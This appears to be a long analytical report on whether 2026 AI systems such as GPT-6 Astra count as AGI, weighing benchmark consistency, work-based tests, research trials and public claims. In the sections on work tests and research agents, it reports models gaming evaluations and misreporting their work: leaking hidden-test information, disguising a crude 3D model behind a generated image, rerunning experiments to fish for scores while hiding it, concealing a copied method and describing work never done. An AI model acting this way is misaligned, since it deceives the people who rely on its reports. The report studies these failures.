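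The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but on average got all 16 answers right for only 86% of the families. Results for four of the 18 models show how the drop arises.

| Model | Single try | At least one of four tries at a question | All four tries at a question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
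| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra answers the same question four times, it almost always gets all four answers right or all four wrong. Three extra tries raise its success rate by a tenth of a percentage point. GPT-6 Luna is less consistent, but its tries aren't independent either. If they were, it would get at least one of four right 99.6% of the time and all four right 31% of the time.

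Failures on different questions in the same family, by contrast, are nearly independent. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four tries right on 93.8% of questions. If failures were independent, it would do so on all four questions in 77.4% of families, and the actual figure was 80.5%. Much of the drop in the last column therefore comes from requiring success on four different questions rather than from inconsistent answers to the same question.

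This casts doubt on Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that leading models rarely fail for lack of underlying capability. They base it on the models solving nearly every family at least once, but a model meets that standard if it gets a single answer right in 16 tries at four different questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the simplest explanation for those failures is that the model lacks the ability.

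The 86% is also weaker evidence against the models than it seems. A system that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 85% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had answered wrongly, so the leading models probably fail less often on everyday questions of the same difficulty. The results show that these models have odd gaps, mostly in vision (73% of the wrong answers), rather than the moderate success that defines fake AGI.

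### How consistent are people?

Kelly and colleagues also gave one question from each family to four people, who worked without calculators or other tools. They answered 90.8% of the questions correctly, a lower score than those of the five best models. The questions favoured the people, because the researchers had kept a family only if at least three of the four could answer its first question. Before that step, the people's accuracy was 80.3%. Some of their errors resembled typical chatbot errors. For example, when the researchers asked about an event that had never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

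Nobody repeated the questions with the same people, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. If a person made independent errors at a rate of 9.2%, they would have a 21% chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row, but that estimate is probably too low. People's errors may cluster on particular questions, as the models' do, and someone who knew that one mistake would ruin the result might work more carefully.

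People are inconsistent at work that needs judgment too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 graders marked programming assignments using the same written criteria. Their marks showed almost no agreement, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. In clinical examinations for British doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail results.

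METR's figures contain no human success rate either. The time for a task is normally an average over the people who completed it, which leaves out those who failed. On some tasks nobody succeeded, and METR had to use an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to account for failed human attempts and found that the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, because some tasks were harder for people than the successful times suggested. A 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model is half as reliable as a professional on 12-hour tasks. To allow that comparison, METR would have to publish how often professionals complete such tasks on the first attempt.

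The argument that people are fallible too has some support on easy questions, where the best models now make fewer errors than unaided people. It is not known whether people would also be less consistent than the models on the same questions.

### When checking or retrying makes a system dependable

Checking each step and retrying failures can make a chain of unreliable steps more reliable. Suppose the permit office has a perfect check after each of the five steps, and the system gets one more try whenever it fails. If the tries are independent, a step that works 75% of the time then works 94% of the time, and the office completes 72% of applications correctly instead of 24%. With two extra tries per step, it completes 92% correctly.

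Real checks miss some errors, and then more tries don't help beyond a certain point. Suppose a system is right 60% of the time and keeps trying until a checker accepts its answer. The checker accepts every correct answer and also a share *m* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4*m*)

If the checker misses one error in ten, 94% of the accepted answers are correct, but if it misses half, only 75% are. The checker's quality limits this accuracy, however many times the system tries. Formal mathematics is the ideal case because a computer can check every step of a proof, so even a model that finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts can be valuable.

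Using a second AI model as the checker is riskier, because models tend to fail the same questions. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same question, while the other three questions caused few problems. Two models that agree on such a question may be making the same mistake. Letting a model reason for longer sometimes works better than retrying. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right for 74% of the families at its low reasoning setting and for 92% at a much higher one. However, extra reasoning hardly improved Gemini 4 Carbon's results on visual questions.

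Checking a system's work takes time. If a caseworker needs 60 minutes to write a report and 10 to check the system's draft, she spends an average of 34 minutes per report, even though she has to rewrite 40% of them from scratch. If checking takes 50 minutes because she has to read the whole file again, the average is 74 minutes, and she would be faster without the system. At a 60% success rate, the system saves her time only if checking a draft takes less than 60% of the time she would need to write the report herself.

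A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* says that users need a higher success rate when results are hard to verify or failure has serious consequences. A check is also useful only if it comes before anyone acts on the answer. An ambulance service can't send ambulances to five addresses and keep the best result, so a dispatch system that is right 60% of the time would be unacceptable, even if an assistant with the same success rate were good for writing reports.

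## Whether test scores predict success at real work

In February 2026, the best AI system did at least as well as a professional on 74% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work. The best system on the Remote Labor Index, a test made from freelance projects, succeeded on only 4%. In both tests, experts compare the AI's product with a professional's (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). A minister who had seen only one of these results might expect to replace most office staff or might not buy the system at all, depending on which result it was.

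A high success rate is evidence of general ability only if the test resembles the work people want done. Even then, the rate may be too high if the system had seen the answers, or too low if it lacked tools it needed.

### Why a score can be too high or too low

A test score overstates a system's ability if the answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear case in October 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper. The model searched the starting code for "SDPO" and based its method on a partial copy of SDPO, without mentioning this in its write-up. Owen and Bye attribute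 its score mostly to memorisation.

Contamination is often harder to establish. OpenAI's o3 solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that OpenAI had funded the test and had access to its data while developing o3. This access may have raised the score, but it doesn't prove that the score was inflated. Systems with web access can also find answers online. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a date that has now passed, so a system asked to analyse the energy market of early 2025 may be able to look up what happened.

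Developers who don't have the answers can still prepare a model for a format they know. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that teams tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test set published in advance. In the best-documented example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour code of the ARC-AGI puzzles although the prompt didn't explain it. A model can also exploit the scoring during the test. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests.

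Test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results a judge can assess by looking or listening, so it has many animation and 3D modelling projects but no tasks such as calming an angry customer. In both the Index and GDPval, the system gets a complete brief, works alone and hands in one set of files. Neither test measures the ability to find out what a manager wants or to revise work after criticism, which employees often have to do.

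AI graders can also inflate scores. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of the projects done by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.25%, according to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't show its crude 3D model. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which current AI systems do unreliably.

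Weak tools lower a system's score. In the first runs of the Remote Labor Index, each system had one hour for projects that had taken freelancers 29 hours on average, and its computer lacked much of the relevant software. By July 2026, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise their drafts. The best score had risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, but we can't credit the whole rise to better models. Better tools weren't enough by themselves either, since Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first systems and still scored only 4%. On another test, ARC-AGI-3, two changes to the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

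### Tests made from paid work

Brand and Burnham compare three tests, and only the Remote Labor Index uses real commissions. Its 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Experts wrote the tasks for the other two, GDPval and APEX-Agents. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and it places each task among irrelevant files and half-finished projects, much like a real office computer. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives more recent results for APEX-Agents.

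Two other tests use work from particular companies. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and held them to the standards Epoch sets for its employees. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a programming test that uses private code licensed from real companies, with solutions that are not on the internet.

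| Test | Sample | Who or what judges the work | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, about 7 hours each | Experts, who compare it with a professional's | 74% at least as good (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in three professions, about 2 hours each | An AI with a list of required facts | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026); 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5, later in 2026) |
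| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, about 29 hours each | Experts, who compare it with the freelancer's | 15.8% at least as good (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| Epoch's own work | Five categories of staff task | Epoch, by its standards for employees | 65% of requirements met (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |
| Real-SWE | Ten tasks on private company code | The test's own scoring of each attempt | 38.8% resolved (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |

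The two APEX-Agents results appear to come from different versions of the test, so they are only a rough guide to progress. Real-SWE is so small that one task accounts for a tenth of the score. The GDPval result is the oldest in the table, and newer models would probably do better.

The Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index's projects by how long they had taken people and found that the models did no worse on the longer ones, so length doesn't explain why the index is so hard. The models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. METR's time horizons, which treat longer tasks as harder, therefore don't fit this wider range of work.

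A success rate of 15.8% may also be too low to save money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, while the original clients had paid an average of $600. If every attempt used the full $150, each acceptable result would cost about $950. The actual cost is lower because many attempts used less than the limit, but the client would also have to pay someone to find the acceptable results.

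Epoch's 65% is the share of requirements that the models met, not the share of tasks they completed acceptably. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it, so by that standard the models' success rate was zero. If a report had to meet ten requirements and a system had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would produce a fully acceptable report only about 1% of the time.

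The models also tended to meet the easier requirements. They proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee who checked only whether the report was complete would have missed the error.

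Epoch's test can't measure what share of Epoch's work AI can do, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first tries. Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, AI will keep failing the test even as staff hand over more of their work.

### A shop and the wider economy

Running a business is a harder test than completing a project, because nobody supplies a brief and mistakes accumulate. Huxiu reports that a small San Francisco shop run by an AI lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without proper thought. Many new shops with human managers lose money too, so the loss is weak evidence of bad management. The two mistakes are stronger evidence, because a competent manager would probably avoid them, but a single shop can't show how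 often AI managers make them.

If high scores meant that AI could do most office jobs, we would expect large effects on the economy eventually. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 broad indicators of such a transformation, and seven showed no evidence of one as of May 2026. This fits both the view that AI is less capable at work than its scores suggest and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. We therefore can't tell from economy-wide figures which explanation is right.

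### Can AI agents do original research?

Research is a useful case because AI companies say they are building automated researchers, and because finding a good question or abandoning a bad idea is hard to turn into a test item. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tests agents' research ability with a method called shadow evaluation, in which an agent is given the central question of a paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's own authors grade the result as a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders know the question thoroughly.

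Kirgis and colleagues think this is better evidence than getting an AI-written paper past ordinary reviewers. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones.

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in a table's data that could make a model's predictions unreliable. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and credits for running experiments.

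The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although the researchers had to fix a bug in the harness. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was poor judgment. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data and, when these failed, concluded that no method of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "huge leap". AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

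Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the researchers were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself into superintelligence, which the paper acknowledges could have influenced the design. But another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of the same mistakes on the second question, even with OpenAI's own harness, although it spent its $3,000 too quickly rather than too slowly.

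Owen and Bye's experiment had a numerical result, so it depended less on the graders' opinions. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, to find a new training method without using the internet, and gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for this, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

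The models' reports made these results look better than they were. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The agents in the Kirgis study dropped attractive claims when their experiments contradicted them, so misleading reports aren't inevitable, but a manager can't assume that an agent's report is accurate.

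Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering but lacked judgment and creativity. Owen and Bye, however, found that models failed to match SDPO even when they had memorised the paper or been given its text, so carrying out a good idea was difficult too. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so its failure may understate what it could do without the restriction.

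The same weaknesses appear in other sciences. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories suggested unpublished follow-ups to their own work, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

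Agents do much better at research with a fixed target. In a contest run by the AI company Prime Intellect, they tried to cut the number of steps needed to train a small language model from a starting point of 3,290. The human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, though no agent found a fundamentally new method. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports a more ambitious claim, that Sol carried out a late stage of another model's training from a rather vague prompt. That would be real work at a leading company. But Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the models doesn't mention it, so outsiders have little to check.

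### Where success is beyond dispute

AI has succeeded at real work in mathematics, and others can check the results without trusting the developer's account. Huxiu reports that on 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, including one that had been open since 1999. OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript and proofs that a computer can check step by step.

In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems. The mathematician who maintained the list replied that the model had only found solutions that other people had already published, and OpenAI withdrew the post. A computer check would not have caught the mistake, because a proof copied from the literature is still valid, so someone who knows the field also has to check whether a result is new.

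Test scores were a good predictor of this success. After o3 solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, later models improved until Astra reached 98% on the hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. During the same period, AI went from searching the literature to proving new results. The scores carried over because both the test and the work involve exactly stated problems and proofs that either hold or don't. However, we can't calculate a success rate from the ten solutions without knowing how many problems the model attempted. The solutions are also little evidence of how well the model would do other parts of a mathematician's job, such as supervising a student.

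### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that would be much more like a job. Ng thinks that businesses claim AGI is near by setting a lower bar than the public has in mind, and that this has misled students choosing what to study and executives choosing what to fund. His test is meant to match the public's understanding that AGI could do most or all knowledge work.

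The test subject is either an AI or a skilled professional, working on a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. The subject might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls while receiving feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

This would avoid several problems with benchmarks. A developer can't train a model on tasks that a judge hasn't invented yet, and the judge can choose work that no program could grade. The training period also tests whether the system can learn a job, which Chollet considers essential. The AI gains nothing by seeming human, unlike in the original Turing test. Ng recalls that programs in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on that test, fooled judges partly by imitating human typing errors.

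Ng doesn't say how many jobs a system must pass, but one is not enough. Suppose a system can do 60% of the jobs that judges might choose. If they pick jobs at random, it has a 60% chance of passing one, a 22% chance of passing all three if they pick three, and a 0.6% chance of passing all ten if they pick ten. But a system that could do 95% of the jobs would fail at least one of ten about 40% of the time, so requiring it to pass every job would often reject a system that was very nearly general. The organisers would have to decide how many failures to allow.

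Testing a model on real work would also require skilled people to do the same jobs for comparison, and enough judges that one person's taste doesn't decide the result. A test with ten jobs of several days each would be expensive to repeat for every new model. This is probably the main reason to keep using benchmarks, which a developer can run overnight.

Simulations could approximate real work more cheaply. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models worked through simulated nine-hour days. Their responsibilities changed during the day, and they had to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, but 13 models completed fewer than 20%. The leading models may therefore be much closer to doing whole jobs than the rest,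 though a simulated office can't include every problem that real colleagues and customers create.

### Which scores have predicted performance at work

Test scores have best predicted success at work with a clear goal and a reliable way to check the result, such as proving a stated theorem. Benchmarks for building and running software also gave roughly correct predictions in the Kirgis study, where the agents handled the engineering better than most of the surveyed collaborators had expected. But those benchmarks did not predict that the agents would choose poor data or keep working on a failed idea.

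Scores are also better at ranking models than at showing how much work a model can do. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge accepted far too many projects by the newer models, but its ranking of the models closely matched the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90. David Rein, a researcher at METR, told Science News in early 2025 that the benchmark results companies publish "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world" but can help people compare models.

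A ranking helps a ministry that has already decided to buy a system choose which one, but it doesn't show whether even the best system is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's combined index of benchmark results. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The share of test tasks a system passes has been a poor guide to the share of jobs it could take over. Brand and Burnham expected that even systems with very high scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would change how people work rather than replace them, because staff would spend more time delegating tasks and checking results. A ministry would learn more by giving the system a random sample of its own cases, including incomplete and badly written ones, and counting how many results its caseworkers would accept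 unchanged. If the ministry instead accepted a system as AGI because it scored 74% on GDPval, and caseworkers then had to redo most of the files, the system could be a fake AGI even though the score was accurate.

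## How GPT-6 Astra was judged by executives, testers and researchers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within a week, executives, test designers and academics had reached opposite conclusions about whether it was AGI. They disagreed mostly about which scores mattered and what standard to apply, and little about the scores themselves, though some people also confused Astra's results with those of other systems.

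### What Brockman and Huang said

At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. He considered it "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI.

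OpenAI did not formally declare Astra to be AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing" and predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI's launch post uses "AGI" only in the names of the ARC-AGI tests. According to the Australian technology magazine Information Age, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also thought it was "sort of" here. A declaration would no longer have affected OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, because the two companies had dropped their AGI clause in April.

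Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was much less cautious, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulating OpenAI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) explains that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company built OpenAI's data centre there.

Huang's post contained no definition, and his earlier remarks don't supply a consistent one. In March, he accepted a test proposed by the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which an AI starts a technology company and builds it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune reported that Huang added, "didn't say forever", so the company could later lose its value. Nobody had shown that Astra could pass even this version. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he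 also told investors that the AGI milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. But if AGI can arrive for certain tasks, the word "general" no longer distinguishes it from narrow AI.

The AGI Society found no definition of AGI in Brockman's or Huang's remarks, but The Next Web reports that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". That phrase would not help a tester much. In comments to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans the phrase referred to, what the system had to be smarter at, and what tools and memory the system could use.

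### Who agreed and who objected

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, objected within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* by the research and consulting firm Forrester. Forrester also criticised Huang for not defining the term but agreed with his conclusion. Other responses appeared in Musser's article and in Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026).

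| Who | Verdict | Standard given |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester | AGI, but "barely competent" | Software that learns new skills, collaborates and builds tools as it pursues goals |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | AGI arrived with the first large language models | An open-ended range of tasks, which comes with mastery of language |
| ARC Prize | Does not claim that Astra is AGI | The ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human |
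| Gary Marcus | Huang's claim lacks evidence | Ten tasks from a bet, of which AI must do eight |
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | Very doubtful | A match for all human cognitive capabilities |
| Rebecca Johnson | The evidence doesn't establish it | None, because she thinks no definition is stable enough |
| Basil Halperin, economist, University of Virginia | Not AGI | The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult |
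| Joscha Bach, AI researcher | Today's machines don't qualify | Better learning and reasoning from far less text |

Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, so it can't have written them to fit Astra. But a system at its first stage of AGI only has to work well "within a specific domain under close supervision", which could describe a good specialist program. Forrester also admits that Astra loses what it has learned when a run ends and doesn't build up shared knowledge with a user as a colleague would.

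Walsh said he was confident that Astra could not do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. He is probably right, since Astra got about 3% of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam wrong on a single try. People made mistakes on that test too, so such failures rule out AGI only under a standard as strict as his.

Ben Goertzel, who had used Astra, told Musser that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point is a weak objection because Goertzel is an expert, and most definitions of AGI require a machine to match people rather than do things they can't. The lack of creativity matters more, but only under a standard that requires creativity.

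### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which has a journal on AGI research, compared Astra with tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. It also listed OpenAI's results on several current benchmarks. The table adds scores for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and for the best of Anthropic's Claude models, all from OpenAI's launch post.

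| Test | What it asks a system to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer as a person would, using ordinary programs | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out difficult multi-step work, which OpenAI classes as computer use | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
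| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do programming and system tasks by typing commands | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench | Automate business processes, which OpenAI classes as professional work | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

These percentages measure different things. The OSWorld figure gives partial credit and covers only tasks that work without internet access. Astra could have scored 72.6% by finishing about 73 of every 100 tasks, or by getting most of the way through all of them and finishing none, a difference that would matter a great deal to an employer.

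OpenAI's table also contains no human scores, so it doesn't show what share of people Astra can match. The results do support the claim that Astra improved on its predecessor, especially at programming and automation.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI revised some of its published numbers. Astra's reported hallucination rate on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. The mathematics score for Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78% before rising again. OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and setup. That is plausible, and not every change favoured Astra. However, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders can't judge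 how much random variation to expect.

### How one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra's most striking result came from ARC-AGI-3, the set of simple games without instructions. Each game takes many actions, and the software around the model determines what the model remembers from one request to the next.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse previous work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

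| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores are the best result in each column, so they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter and 98.6% with it. Extra reasoning made little difference with the adapter, and even the lowest score with it was far above the highest score without it. This suggests that Astra could work out most of the games but had trouble retaining what it had worked out. The maximum-effort run also cost less with the adapter, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

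The test penalises extra actions, so the 62.7% is not a success rate. A system could get the same score by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, since (1 ÷ 1.26)² is about 0.63, or by matching the baseline on 62.7% of equally weighted levels and failing the rest. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline.

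The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models because it runs every company's model the same way, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter gives a more natural comparison between Astra and people, because people who play the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago. OpenAI says its settings for the test better match real use and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

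ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no such tools. The programs came from PRO-LONG and the 62.7% score came from the Standard harness, but Forrester mentions them together as though they came from the same run. The programs are evidence that Astra can build tools, but they don't explain its Standard score.

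### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

In his dispute with Huang, Marcus referred to a bet he had made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI than Marcus. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

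| Level expected | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
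| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

A system that passed every task in the first two rows would have only six passes, so it would also need at least two of the four hardest tasks to reach eight. This supports Forrester's objection that several tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Roytburg describes the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, but very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-level screenplay, so failing to reach eight would not show that a system was less capable than an ordinary adult.

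Astra's published results clearly relate to only part of the list. Its success at ARC-AGI-3 is encouraging for the video-game task, although the benchmark's games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Astra also helped show that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, down from 240, which is real research but not obviously a Nobel-level discovery. Its benchmark scores are little evidence of whether it can follow a film or write a good obituary.

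The bet also allows more help than a customer would normally have. To adapt a system to a task, developers may use up to roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, provided they don't build ten completely separate systems. Brundage could therefore win even if no single unmodified model could do eight of the tasks. A panel of judges will decide whether AI has succeeded, and may consult anyone it likes.

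### Astra under each view of AGI

Each of the main views of AGI needs different evidence, and for several of them the evidence on Astra is missing.

| View | Evidence on Astra | Verdict or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is a level of performance compared with skilled adults (Morris and colleagues) | High scores in mathematics, mixed scores elsewhere | Undecided without results from skilled adults on a broad range of tasks |
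| AGI matches an educated adult in ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Benchmarks that cover some of the abilities | Undecided without a score in all ten areas, including long-term memory |
| AGI learns new tasks as efficiently as people (Chollet and ARC Prize) | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Passes this test, but ARC Prize does not claim AGI because the games are closed and predictable |
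| Broad but fallible systems are already AGI (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig; the *Nature* commentary) | Handles language, mathematics, programming and computer use | Yes, but so were earlier models |
| AGI outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 41.4% on AutomationBench; no score in the launch post for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of office work | Not shown |
| AGI is whatever powerful institutions accept | Huang accepts it; OpenAI made no formal declaration | Depends on whose acceptance counts |
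| The label should be dropped (Toner and others) | OpenAI rates Astra's cybersecurity abilities as "critical" | No verdict on AGI, but a reason to take precautions |

Agüera y Arcas gave the one clear "yes", but he thinks AGI arrived years before September 2026. He and Huang both accept that AGI exists, but they would date its arrival differently.

Governments may find the cybersecurity rating the most useful. Without its usual safeguards, Astra could find unknown weaknesses in well-protected software and exploit them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advised watching for specific dangers. Officials who followed that advice would act on this ability without waiting for agreement on whether Astra was AGI.

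### Does Astra meet the definition of fake AGI?

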